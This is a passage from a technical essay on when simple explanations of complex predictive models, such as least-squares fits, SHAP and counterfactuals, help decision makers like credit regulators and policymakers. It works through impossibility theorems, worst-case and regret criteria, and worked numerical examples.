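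The explained models have about the same squared error as a regression on a single commercial credit score (0.1031), which is easy to miss when they are compared with simple models. The advantage of complex models over simple ones here has little to do with boosted trees, since an ordinary linear regression on all 518 variables has an error of 0.0959, close to the trees' 0.0934. The five-variable models are less accurate mainly because they use so few variables.

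### Downturn risk

In the second part of the study, the regulator cares only about how well the score predicts repayment in a downturn, while the lender gives the downturn a weight of 20 per cent. The study adds 50,000 recently rejected card applicants and assumes, for illustration, that all of them would repay in good times and default in a downturn.

| Score | Squared error, good times | Squared error, downturn | Defaulters approved, downturn |
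|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no rule | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 64.8% |
| The same, general explainer | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 64.0% |
| The same, targeted explainer | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 63.5% |
| Lender's simple model | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 67.8% |
| Regulator's simple model | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 67.7% |
| Regulator's complex model | 0.1305 | 0.1513 | 62.1% |

The general explainer achieves 81 per cent of the possible reduction in downturn error and the targeted one 84 per cent. The results are close because a history of credit trouble predicts both default and rejection, so both explainers select similar variables. Both have only a small effect on lending. Even under the regulator's ideal score, the lender would approve 62 per cent of the people who go on to default in a downturn.

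*Unpacking the Black Box* reports that both the lender and the regulator prefer the explained complex models to any simple one. For the lender, this depends on who sets the simple model's coefficients. Under the lender's weights, the average error is about 0.130 for the complex model with either explainer, 0.142 for the regulator's simple model and 0.123 for the lender's simple model. In the game, the regulator would set the coefficients, so 0.142 is the relevant comparison and the claim holds. A lender who could choose their own five-variable model would prefer it to an explained complex one.

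### What the regulator has to know

The regulator can choose a targeted explainer only if they know where the lender's aims differ from their own. Proposition 1 also relies on this knowledge, because it assumes that the lender fills the unexplained part of the score with honest predictions. A lender who secretly wanted a wider gap between groups could hide the gap in that part and still satisfy every coefficient. The lender can do this if the explanation uses five correlated variables, but not if it includes group membership, because the explanation then fixes each group's average score whatever the lender's motives are.

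Squared loss matters just as much because it splits the lender's problem into two independent parts. The split no longer holds for a lender who earns a profit on each good loan above an approval threshold, because that payoff jumps at the threshold. The three economists expect similar results for yes-or-no decisions, with the payoff lost by using simple models depending on applicants near the threshold, but they don't prove this. They also note that a penalty on the *square* of the group gap could change the best explainer, which might then need variables that predict repayment as well as group membership. All the explanations in the model are linear regressions, so the theorems don't cover tools such as SHAP, although the paper mentions SHAP as an example of a simple description.

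A regulator who can use a fully disclosed algorithm has less need for a targeted explanation. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) finds that the best way to regulate private firms that may discriminate is to require disclosure of the algorithm and leave the training procedure unrestricted. The regulator could also punish bad results, but results come late, and it is hard to tell a bad score from bad luck. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes rules that apply before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Requiring a set of coefficients is a rule of the second kind, which the paper considers less rigid than rules set before training and less blunt than penalties after deployment.

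## Which of the negative results depend on separable payoffs?

The regulator of credit scores could rely on an explanation because they knew what the lender wanted. Yang and colleagues also prove three theorems in which an explanation guarantees nothing to a decision maker who can't rule out any model as the true one. Theorem 3 is about explanations fitted to slightly the wrong inputs, Theorem 4 about decision makers who guard against the worst input, and Theorem 5 about those who are unsure how often each input occurs. Theorems 3 and 5 assume a separable payoff, but only Theorem 5 depends on that assumption.

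### Theorem 3: a slightly wrong distribution

Theorems 1 and 2 require a least-squares fit to exactly the distribution of inputs that the decision maker will face, but in practice analysts usually fit a line to a sample. Theorem 3 assumes that the payoff is separable, that any bounded function could be the true model, and that the same kinds of simple model are intelligible for every output. Under these assumptions, there are wrong distributions, arbitrarily close to the right one, whose least-squares explanations don't raise the guaranteed average payoff of any action.

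For example, suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the decision maker understands only constants. The analyst gives 1 per cent extra weight to the single input x = 1, so the explanation of a model f is

m = 0.99·E[f] + 0.01·f(1).

For x², this is 0.34 instead of 0.333. Suppose a function g equals 1 everywhere except at x = 1, where it equals −99. Its weighted mean is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, so its explanation is zero. Its true mean is 1, because a single input has probability zero. Adding c·g to a model therefore leaves the explanation unchanged but moves the true mean by c, which can be any number. If adopting a programme pays y − 0.3, the explanation 0.34 is consistent with both an average gain of 0.03 and an average loss of a million.

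(The formula for g in the proof by Yang and colleagues gives −98 at x = 1, which leaves a weighted mean of 0.01 instead of zero. The theorem survives the correction.)

The example doesn't depend on separability. Changing a single output, f(1), to 100m − 99·E[f] makes the explanation of any model f equal m. Suppose everyone loses 10 under a scheme, so f = −10. If the one person at x = 1 gains 1,024 instead, the explanation is again 0.34. That person has probability zero in the true population, so the change doesn't affect the average payoff from any action, whatever the form of the payoff.

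The same argument works for larger sets of intelligible models. If Φ has D dimensions, the analyst's error consists of extra weight on D inputs, chosen so that an intelligible model's values there determine the whole model. A model has the explanation φ if its residual satisfies D linear equations, one for each dimension of Φ. We can solve these equations by changing the model's outputs at the D chosen inputs. As long as no single input has positive probability, this change doesn't affect average payoffs. So for every model there is another with the same average payoffs and the explanation φ, and the conclusion of Theorem 3 holds for every payoff function.

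Theorem 3 shows only that some nearby distribution is bad, but most nearby distributions are, because the density ratio between two populations is rarely an intelligible model.

How much this matters depends on how far an output can go. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, the error in the 1 per cent example is

m − E[f] = 0.01·(f(1) − E[f]),

which is never more than 0.01 in size. An explanation of 0.34 then means that the true mean lies between 0.333 and 0.343, so adopting at a cost of 0.3 pays at least 0.033. That is as much as the decision maker could get by understanding x² completely.

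The same contrast appears in research on missing data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a study in which some outcomes are unobserved and nothing is known about them. The data place no limits on the average outcome if outcomes are unbounded, but if outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the data confine the average to an interval as wide as the unobserved share. For instance, if outcomes are observed for 90 per cent of people and average 0.5, the overall average lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

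A finite sample is a harder case than 1 per cent of extra weight. Suppose an analyst fits a constant to 1,000 people from a continuous population. Averages of continuous functions over the sample and the population nearly agree, which is the sense of closeness that the theorem uses. But the true model could take any values at inputs outside the sample without changing the explanation. Even if its outputs lie between 0 and 1, its mean over the population could be anywhere in that range.

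Statisticians avoid this problem by fixing the model first and then asking how often a random sample would give a misleading estimate. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the mean output over 1,000 random draws is within 0.043 of the true mean at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the model. Theorem 3 instead concerns the worst model for a sample that is already fixed.

The statisticians' approach also fails without a limit on outputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the classical Bahadur–Savage theorem, which implies that no method can give finite confidence intervals for a mean that are valid for every distribution. For example, if one person in 100,000 loses a million, the mean falls by 10, but 99 per cent of samples of 1,000 people don't include such a person.

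### Theorem 4: the worst input

For a decision maker who fears the worst input, like the regulator who bans self-driving cars because of ice, an action's guarantee is its lowest payoff across all consistent models and all inputs. According to Theorem 4, no explanation from any explainer changes this guarantee for any action. Adding more intelligible models doesn't help, as long as Φ has finitely many dimensions.

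Yang and colleagues don't assume separability here. They assume that any bounded function could be the true model, and that the payoff from each action depends on "one dimension of output". This means the payoff depends on the outputs only through a single weighted sum, but it can depend on that sum in any way.

The main step is Proposition 1. For any explanation and any value of the weighted sum, all but finitely many inputs have a consistent model that takes that value there, and the model may differ between inputs. For example, take least squares with continuous inputs and a model that equals x² everywhere except at x = 0.5, where it equals −1,000. This model has the same explanation as x², namely x − 1/6, because the output at a single input doesn't affect any average.

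The result also holds when the inputs involved have positive probability. For example, if the explanation is the constant m, the true model could be 0.1 above m for 99 per cent of inputs and 9.9 below it for the other 1 per cent.

Some explainers do fix the output at particular inputs. For example, the line through the two ends fixes f(0) and f(1) but leaves every output in between free. An output that can't occur at x = 0 can therefore still occur at x = 0.001, where it does almost the same harm if the payoff varies continuously with the input. The proof uses this continuity, although the theorem doesn't list it as an assumption.

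The restriction to one dimension of output is unnecessary, and it excludes some natural payoffs. In the treatment example, a policymaker who counts harm to a patient double has the payoff y₁ − max(y₀ − y₁, 0) from treating, which depends separately on the outcomes without treatment (y₀) and with it (y₁).

Theorem 4 extends to any payoff that is continuous in the input, however the payoff depends on the outputs. No explanation changes the worst-input guarantee for such a payoff.

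To prove this, let the output have M entries, and let K be the set of models that the explainer Γ maps to zero. The models consistent with an explanation φ are those of the form φ + k, with k in K. At a given input x, there are two possibilities:

- The vectors k(x) cover all of M-dimensional space. Then any output y can occur at x, because some k has k(x) = y − φ(x).
- They don't. Then some non-zero vector w satisfies w·k(x) = 0 for every k in K. Call such an input *pinned*.

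Suppose x₁, …, xₙ are different pinned inputs, with vectors w₁, …, wₙ. Let sᵢ be the model whose output is wᵢ at xᵢ and zero everywhere else, and let φᵢ be its explanation. Since Γ is linear and leaves φᵢ unchanged, it maps sᵢ − φᵢ to zero. Every pinned input xⱼ therefore satisfies

wⱼ·φᵢ(xⱼ) = wⱼ·sᵢ(xⱼ),

which is positive if j = i and zero otherwise. It follows that none of the explanations φ₁, …, φₙ is a combination of the others. Φ has room for at most dim Φ such models, so there are at most dim Φ pinned inputs.

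For any unpinned input x and any output y, some consistent model outputs y at x. If x is pinned, there are unpinned inputs arbitrarily close to it, where the payoff from y is almost the same. The lowest payoff across consistent models and inputs is therefore the lowest payoff across all inputs and outputs, just as it was before the explanation.

The extension allows the payoff to jump as the output changes, so it covers the village whose power line overloads. It also covers the policymaker who counts only people with x above 0.8, because the payoff at every input still equals the limit of the payoffs as inputs approach it from one side.

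The result needs a continuous range of inputs. If the only inputs are dry, wet and icy roads, and the regulator understands a separate figure for each, the explanation determines the model's output for all three. But this stops working as the number of categories grows. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations. A linear regression on them has 21 coefficients, so it can determine the model's output for at most 21 of those combinations.

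In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion without using payoffs. They study whether feature-attribution methods such as SHAP help a user infer how a model behaves near one case, for instance whether raising a feature would raise the output. They prove that, for classes of models as rich as ordinary neural networks, the user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing, because models with the same attribution can behave in completely different ways near that case.

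This test also uses the worst model, but it measures success by probabilities between 0 and 1, so it doesn't depend on infinite losses. Bilodeau and colleagues also find that the methods can fail on average across models, both in theory and on eight standard datasets. They suggest answering specific questions about a model by running it many times on relevant inputs instead.

### Theorem 5: several input distributions

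Theorem 5 shows that explanations can be worthless to decision makers like the regulator who wants a good average in both a usual year and a hard winter. Yang and colleagues had expected explanations to be of intermediate value in such cases.

In the regulator's example, we can number dry, wet and icy roads 0, 1 and 2 and fit a least-squares line to the net benefit of each rule in a usual year. These lines give the right average net benefits for a usual year but not for a hard winter.

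| Rule | Usual year, true and on the line | Hard winter, true | Hard winter, on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 7.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Speed cap | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

A regulator who trusts the lines imposes no limits, because 4.2 is more than 3.6, but the cap is better.

A different explainer solves the problem. A line has two coefficients, so the analyst can choose them to match both averages exactly. The line is 11.26 − 13.43x with no limits and 5.29 − 3.14x with the cap. The regulator then sees the correct figures, 3.2 and 3.4, and chooses the cap.

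Suppose the regulator also worries about a rainy year, in which 50 per cent of days are dry, 45 per cent wet and 5 per cent icy. Adding 2 to the net benefit on dry roads, −13 on wet roads and 7 on icy roads leaves the averages for the usual year and the hard winter unchanged, and therefore the explanation too, but lowers the rainy-year average by 4.5. Any multiple of these changes would also leave the explanation unchanged, so it gives no guarantee about the rainy-year average.

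Theorem 5 generalises this example. No explainer raises the guarantee of any action if the payoff is separable, any bounded function could be the true model, and the set of distributions is convex (it includes all mixtures of its members) and has more dimensions than Φ. The proof uses the counting argument from the extension of Theorem 4, with distributions in place of inputs. An explanation can determine an action's mean output under at most dim Φ linearly independent distributions. Under any other distribution, the mean could be any number.

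Unlike Theorem 4, this result fails for some payoffs that aren't separable. For example, a taxi firm might have committed to using self-driving cars. Its profit per trip, y, depends on the conditions, and limited liability caps its loss at 10 per trip. It can buy insurance, which costs 1 per trip and covers losses beyond 3. The payoff is max(y, −10) without insurance and max(y, −3) − 1 with it.

The firm knows the continuous distribution of conditions for 90 per cent of its trips, but the other 10 per cent could take place in any conditions, so its set of possible distributions has infinitely many dimensions. Suppose the least-squares explanation for the known conditions is a constant profit of 2. Limiting losses can only raise an average, so under every model consistent with this explanation, the known trips have an average payoff of at least 2 without insurance and 1 with it. The other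 trips could all lose as much as the limits allow.

| Choice | Guaranteed average, no explanation | Guaranteed average, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | −10 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 |
| Insurance | −4 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 |

The explanation raises the firm's best guarantee from −4 to 0.8, and the firm no longer buys insurance. With a separable payoff, Theorem 5 would rule this out.

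The next table covers all five theorems.

| Theorem | Result | Separability assumed? | Without separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models with the same least-squares explanation have the same average payoffs | Yes | Fails unless the weights on the output are intelligible models |
| 2 | Taking that explanation literally gives the full-information payoff | Yes | Fails for many payoffs |
| 3 | A fit to a slightly wrong distribution can guarantee nothing | Yes | Still holds if no single input has positive probability |
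| 4 | No explanation helps against the worst input | No, but one dimension of output per action | Still holds, even with several dimensions |
| 5 | No explanation helps with too many possible distributions | Yes | Fails for some payoffs |

### Comparing minus infinity with minus infinity

The main objection to the negative results is that they rely on outputs being able to take any real value. If a separable payoff gives any weight to the output, models can make the payoff arbitrarily low. The guarantee is then minus infinity before the explanation and, by the theorems, remains so afterwards. An action whose payoff doesn't depend on the output, such as declining a programme, has a finite guarantee and so always ranks above actions whose payoff does.

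If every action's payoff depends on the output, the worst-case criterion can't rank the actions. In the treatment example, both y₀ and y₁ could be arbitrarily low for someone, so a policymaker who cares about the worst-off person ranks treating and not treating equally, with or without an explanation. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, note the same problem with statistical data. When both options can be arbitrarily bad, every way of using the data is typically optimal by the worst-case criterion.

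The theorems still have content, because information can raise a guarantee from minus infinity to a finite value. A correct least-squares explanation does this for someone with a separable payoff who cares about the average. Understanding the true model would do it for someone who cares about the worst input, since the outputs of any one model are bounded. The theorems identify cases in which an explanation can't do this, but they don't measure how much the decision maker loses as a result.

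Theorem 4 matters more when payoffs have a lower limit. Such payoffs can't be separable if they depend on the output, because a separable payoff that depends on the output has no lower limit when outputs can be any number. Suppose the taxi firm judges each choice by its worst trip. Whatever the explanation, the firm is guaranteed at least −10 without insurance and at least −4 with it, so it always insures. If the true profit is 2 on every trip, insuring wastes 1 each time, a finite loss that an explanation can't prevent.

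A limit on outputs doesn't help this kind of decision maker either, at least with least squares and continuous inputs. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and adopting a programme costs 0.3, then whatever the explanation, the output at some input could still be 0. Adopting therefore guarantees a payoff of only −0.3, and the cautious choice is to decline. The same limit did help the decision maker in the 1 per cent example, who cared about the average. The objection about infinite losses is therefore weaker against Theorem 4 than against Theorem 3.

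### Reasons for the strict criterion, and an alternative

Yang and colleagues consider the worst case over models because the decision maker can't distinguish between models with the same explanation, so an explanation is reliable only if it helps under all of them. They consider the worst input because it matters to Rawlsian policymakers and because regulators may care most about catastrophic failures.

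They also argue that the many empirical studies that avoid assumptions about how effects vary between people can, by these theorems, guarantee little to anyone who cares about more than the average or has only a sample. They conclude that explanations need theory, in the form of assumptions that rule out some models. They exempt nonparametric estimates, which can take any shape, because these don't compress the model into finitely many numbers, though people may not be able to understand them.

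Critics of worst-case reasoning would instead attribute the negative result for a regression line at least partly to the criterion, which can make even a good experiment worthless. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 because it can make evidence irrelevant. For example, someone who follows it when choosing between treatments ignores the results of a randomised trial. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide class of policy choices, in which it is optimal under the criterion to keep the status quo and disregard all data.

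Manski prefers to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best action under the true model. Using this criterion changes the conclusion of Theorem 4. Suppose a policymaker judges the programme that costs 0.3, with outputs between 0 and 1, by how the worst-off person fares. Without an explanation, the largest possible regret is 0.3 from adopting, if someone gains nothing, and 0.7 from declining, if everyone gains 1, so the policymaker adopts the programme.

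Suppose the policymaker now learns from a least-squares explanation that the mean gain is 0.5. The worst-off person can't gain more than the mean, so declining gives up at most 0.2, while adopting could still lose 0.3. The policymaker switches to declining, and their largest possible regret falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If outputs were unbounded, that regret would fall from infinity to 0.2.

Minimising the largest regret also has drawbacks. Manski reports the statistician Herman Chernoff's objection that removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the remaining options minimises the largest regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave the benefits of a policy uncertain enough, infinitely many decision rules minimise the largest regret, and these rules can lead to different policy choices from the same data.

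## What must be known about the model for an explanation to help?

Yang and colleagues say that Theorems 4 and 5, which show that explanations guarantee nothing, no longer apply once theory rules out some models. Their example is a treatment whose effect never falls as some demographic variable rises. A policymaker who knows this and cares about the worst-off person might learn something from an explanation. Yang and colleagues don't work out the example or ask how much theory is enough.

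Suppose the variable x runs from 0 to 1, so the worst-off person is at x = 0. The line through the model's outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 gives f(0), which is what this policymaker needs. If that line is 0.4 + x and the programme costs 0.3, the payoff from adopting it is at least 0.1 at every input.

The least-squares line doesn't help here, even if we know that the model's output never falls as the input rises. With inputs uniform on [0, 1], the line for x² is x − 1/6. A model that gives −16.3 to the 1 per cent of people with the lowest inputs and 0.50 to everyone else also never falls, and it has the same line. If the low output goes to the lowest share ε of people, the jump must be 1/(6ε(1 − ε)) to keep that line. The jump grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the worst-off person can lose any amount. What must be known about the model therefore depends on which explanation is used. The line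 through the ends was a poor guide to the average payoff, but it is the right one for the worst-off person's payoff.

### Bounded outputs

Some outputs have known limits. A probability of repayment, for instance, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the output is known to lie between 0 and 1, the decision maker understands straight lines, and the policymaker counts only people with x above 0.8.

If the explanation is the constant 0.5, the limits do not help. One model consistent with this explanation outputs 1 for x between 0.25 and 0.75 and 0 elsewhere, and another does the reverse. Both have a mean of 0.5 and are symmetric about the middle, so the least-squares line for each is the constant 0.5. The average output for x above 0.8 is 0 under the first model and 1 under the second, and mixtures of the two give every value in between.

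If the explanation is the constant 0.9, the outputs fall short of 1 by only 0.1 on average. The line is flat only if this shortfall balances around x = 0.5, like weights on a see-saw. The worst model for the policymaker puts as much of the shortfall as possible above 0.8. It does so by placing that part just above 0.8, close to the pivot, and the counterweight at the far left. The output is then 0 from 0.8 to 0.8 + p and from 0 to 0.1 − p, and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying the width of each stretch by the distance of its centre from 0.5 gives the condition for balance:

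p(0.3 + p/2) = (0.1 − p)(0.45 + p/2).

The solution is p ≈ 0.059. The group makes up 0.2 of the population, so its average output is at least 1 − 0.059/0.2 ≈ 0.70. If we knew only the mean, the whole shortfall could lie within the group, and we could guarantee an average of only 0.5 for it.

The same calculation for other flat lines gives the following ranges.

| Explanation | Lowest average output above 0.8 | Highest |
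|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 1 |

If the programme costs 0.4, a policymaker who insists on a guarantee adopts it when the explanation is 0.8 but not when it is 0.7.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem optimal recovery. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) starts from a limited number of measurements of an unknown function and a "model class" of possible functions. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error lies in the middle of the set of functions in the class that fit the measurements. An explanation's coefficients are such measurements. When the explanation is 0.9, the middle of the range for the group is about 0.85, so the literal reading is slightly too optimistic by this standard. A literal reader adopts at any cost below 0.9, someone who minimises the largest possible regret adopts below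 0.85, and someone who wants a guarantee adopts only below 0.70.

A quicker bound works for any weight. An output between 0 and 1 is at least its square, so E[f²] is at most 0.9 when the mean is 0.9, and the mean squared residual is at most 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. By the error formula for input-weighted payoffs, the error is then at most 0.3 × 1.44 ≈ 0.43, and the guarantee is 0.47. This guarantee is much weaker than 0.70, but an analyst who has the whole model can improve it by reporting the mean squared residual next to the line. For the humped model of the training scheme, the mean squared residual is 0.05, which guarantees the worst-off fifth an average gain of 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18 without assuming any limits on outputs. No linear explainer can provide the mean squared residual, because doubling a model quadruples it.

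None of this helps someone who fears the single worst input, because the output there could still be 0.

### Smooth models

A limit on how fast the output changes does help with the worst input. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of x on [0, 1]. The output at any input t then exceeds f(x) by at most L times the distance between t and x. Averaging over all t gives

m ≤ f(x) + L·(x² + (1 − x)²)/2,

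where m is the mean output. The last term is largest at the two ends, where it equals L/2. So f(x) is at least m − L/2 at every input. With a mean of 0.5 and L = 0.4, no one gets less than 0.3, and a programme that costs 0.25 is safe even for a policymaker who considers only the worst-off person.

This guarantee uses only the mean. The model behind it is 0.3 + 0.4x, which a reader of a flat least-squares line can rule out. Let f′(t) be the rate at which the output changes at t. Then

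m − f(0) = ∫ (1 − t)·f′(t) dt,

and a least-squares slope of zero means that ∫ t(1 − t)·f′(t) dt = 0. Subtracting twice the second integral from the first gives

m − f(0) = ∫ (1 − t)(1 − 2t)·f′(t) dt ≤ L/4.

The lowest possible output at x = 0 is therefore 0.4. The model that reaches this minimum rises at the maximum allowed rate from x = 0 to the midpoint and then falls back. The lowest possible output is also 0.4 at the midpoint and at x = 1, and it is higher between these three points.

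The guarantee depends heavily on L. At L = 2, the flat line 0.5 guarantees only that the output is at least 0, which doesn't help a reader who already knows that outputs can't be negative. The guarantee also weakens as the number of inputs grows. If there are d independent inputs, uniform on [0, 1], and each can change the output at the rate L, the true model's output could rise and fall back along all of them at once. The guarantee from a flat regression is then at most m − dL/4, or −1.5 for 20 inputs, m = 0.5 and L = 0.4. Krieg and Ullrich use similar functions to show that some approximation problems are practically impossible in high dimensions.

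### Probabilities instead of exclusions

A Bayesian, who expresses uncertainty as probabilities, wouldn't need to rule any model out but would object to the worst-case criterion because it ignores how probable each model is. For example, one model consistent with an average gain of 0.5 from the training scheme has people in the middle gaining £5,500 and people at either end losing £9,500. For a policymaker who counts only the worst-off fifth, this model makes adopting the scheme look disastrous under that criterion, whether its probability is a half or one in a billion.

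Suppose instead that the decision maker has a probability distribution over true models. After seeing the explanation φ, they expect the residual r(x) to be zero at each input, because it is as likely to be above as below. If the payoff is v(x, a) + y·w(x, a), its expected average is

E[v(x, a)] + E[w(x, a)·φ(x)] + E[w(x, a)·(expected residual at x)].

The last term is zero, so a reader who takes the explanation at face value calculates the correct expected payoff for every action. Taking it at face value is therefore optimal for every payoff that is linear in the output, including all input-weighted ones.

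In the training example, the humped model is 0.5 − 0.5·g(x), where g is the function that leaves the least-squares line unchanged. Its mirror image is 0.5 + 0.5·g(x), under which people at the ends gain the most. The worst-off fifth gain 0.26 on average under the humped model and 0.74 under its mirror image. If the two models are equally likely, the expected gain is 0.5, as the explanation implies, and adopting at a cost of 0.4 is right. Adopting remains better until the probability of the humped model exceeds 71 per cent.

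The argument fails for payoffs that are nonlinear in the output. For example, the village deciding whether to connect a power plant has the payoff y − 1.8y². Someone who takes the constant 0.5 literally expects a payoff of 0.05. But the average of y² is 0.30 under both the humped model and its mirror image, so connecting loses 0.04 on average whichever is true. The errors in y cancel, but they still raise the average of y². A Bayesian with such a payoff also has to know how large the residual is likely to be.

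The condition that the residual averages zero at every input resembles an assumption engineers often make when they compare a computer simulation with reality. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) describes a popular approach that treats the gap between the two as a Gaussian process (a random function) with a mean of zero. That assumption applies before anyone fits the simple model, and the fit may absorb part of the gap. *Orthogonal Gaussian process models* (2016) proposes a random function that is orthogonal to the simple model, as a least-squares residual is. If the residual is also independent of the fitted line, learning the line gives no reason to expect a positive or negative residual, so the zero-average condition holds.

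A decision maker often knows something about the model that suggests how the explanation is wrong. If outputs can't be negative and the explanation is the line x − 1/6, the model's output at x = 0 must be at least 1/6 above the line. Someone who expects diminishing returns should expect the model's output to be above the line in the middle and below it at the ends, which matters if the decision depends on the people at the ends. If the model's owner chose the part that the explanation leaves out, the explanation's errors may all favor the owner.

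The assumption went badly wrong in a test on wage data. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (Kolesár and Rothe, 2016) examines a common way to calculate confidence intervals when a regression line doesn't quite fit. Its inventors had justified it by treating the misfit as random, with a mean of zero at each input, which Kolesár and Rothe consider unrealistic as a literal description. They took wage data on 170,693 American men and invented a "treatment" at age 40 that had no effect. Straight lines fitted to all ages on either side of 40 nevertheless showed a drop of 0.14 in log wages, or about 13 per cent. In samples of 10,000 men, the intervals meant to contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time did so 0.6 per cent of the time.

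The misfit here was a systematic curve, and a quadratic removed nearly all of it. When Kolesár and Rothe used only men within five years of 40, the lines showed a drop of just 0.008. Their proposals include intervals that assume a limit on how sharply the true function curves. This is a smoothness assumption and involves no probabilities over models.

Yang and colleagues count a prior over models as the same kind of assumption as excluding some models. So a Bayesian agrees that theory is necessary but disagrees about the form it must take. The usual reply from optimal recovery is that sometimes there is no sensible way to average over models. Foucart (2023), in *S-Procedure Relaxation*, gives this as the reason for assessing methods by their worst case, but he considers only models that fit prior scientific knowledge. This restriction keeps absurd models from affecting the assessment, provided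 that the knowledge is good enough to exclude them.

### Feature attributions and the behaviour near one input

An explanation's usefulness also depends on prior knowledge when the user wants to know how a model behaves near one case. Bilodeau and colleagues study attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions of all features add up to the output for the case minus the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a baseline to the case.

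With one feature, completeness alone determines the contribution. For the model x² at x = 0.9, with a uniform baseline, the contribution is 0.81 − 0.333 = 0.477. A second model rises in a straight line from −0.56 at x = 0 to 0.99 at x = 0.8, then falls in a straight line to 0.63 at x = 1. It has the same output at 0.9 and the same mean, so the contribution is the same. Yet raising x slightly from 0.9 increases the first model's output and reduces the second's at the same rate.

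Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist if the baseline gives some probability to inputs outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and if the possible models include those that behave as the user suspects inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Their Theorem 3.3 concerns a user who has to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. The user's chances of being right under the least favourable model of each kind add up to at most 1, the same total that a coin toss achieves.

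The attribution can still fail when the model's rate of change is limited, because the proof also works with piecewise linear models that satisfy such a limit. In the calculation above, the same kind of limit gave a guarantee at the worst input because it keeps the output near its average. But it doesn't determine which way the output moves at a particular input.

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also test SHAP on models drawn at random. One of their families can be written as ax² − x, where a has a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability and the case is x = 1. The contribution is 0.36a − 1, while the true slope is 2a − 1. The two have different signs when a lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31 per cent of the time. Their Proposition 3.10 puts the figure above 25 per cent for a range of baselines.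 (The proof needs the average baseline input to be zero, which the proposition doesn't state.)

But the failure in this example comes from reading the sign of the contribution as the sign of the slope, not from the attribution itself. A user with enough theory to know that the model has the form ax² − x can add 1 to the contribution and divide by 0.36 to get a. That determines the whole model, so the user doesn't need to infer the slope from the sign.

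The experiments use real data, for which nobody has such a formula. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and examined 20 test cases per dataset. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tables, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better. On the images, every method performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables were often simple enough for local slopes to be a good guide, which fits the idea that explanations help when the model is simple.

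*VARSHAP* (2025) treats SHAP's dependence on distant inputs as the defect and proposes a more local attribution. A limit on the rate of change does help if one instead runs the model many times, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, a response of size ε must extend over a stretch of at least ε/L, so enough random queries will find it. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries detect a sensitive model more than 90 per cent of the time and never give a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

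### Which restrictions make local explanations informative

Günther and colleagues ask for which classes of possible models a local explanation is informative. An explanation is informative if it narrows down the model's possible outputs on a random sample of other points more than the prediction alone does.

They apply this test to four types of explanation. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature at the case. SHAP gives each feature's contribution to the output for the case. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and age below 40", together with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same label as the case. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different label.

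| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Functions with a limited slope; all polynomials | Functions whose slope is limited and also changes at a limited rate; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
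| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The proofs of the negative results resemble the arguments about least squares. A very flexible model can produce any outputs on a finite sample and still match the explanation by changing elsewhere. For a gradient, the change can be confined to a tiny region around the case. But a tree of depth K has at most 2^K different outputs, so once it fits enough points, it can't change freely elsewhere. The nearest counterfactual is informative even for complex models because it shows that every closer input has the same label as the case. However, Günther and colleagues point out that practical algorithms search by rules of thumb and aren't guaranteed to find the nearest one.

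If one gradient or one set of SHAP values is uninformative for a class of models, any finite number of them is also uninformative. In this result, an explanation is informative only if it lets the user rule out models with certainty. A Bayesian might well learn from a thousand gradients that all point the same way, but Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future work.

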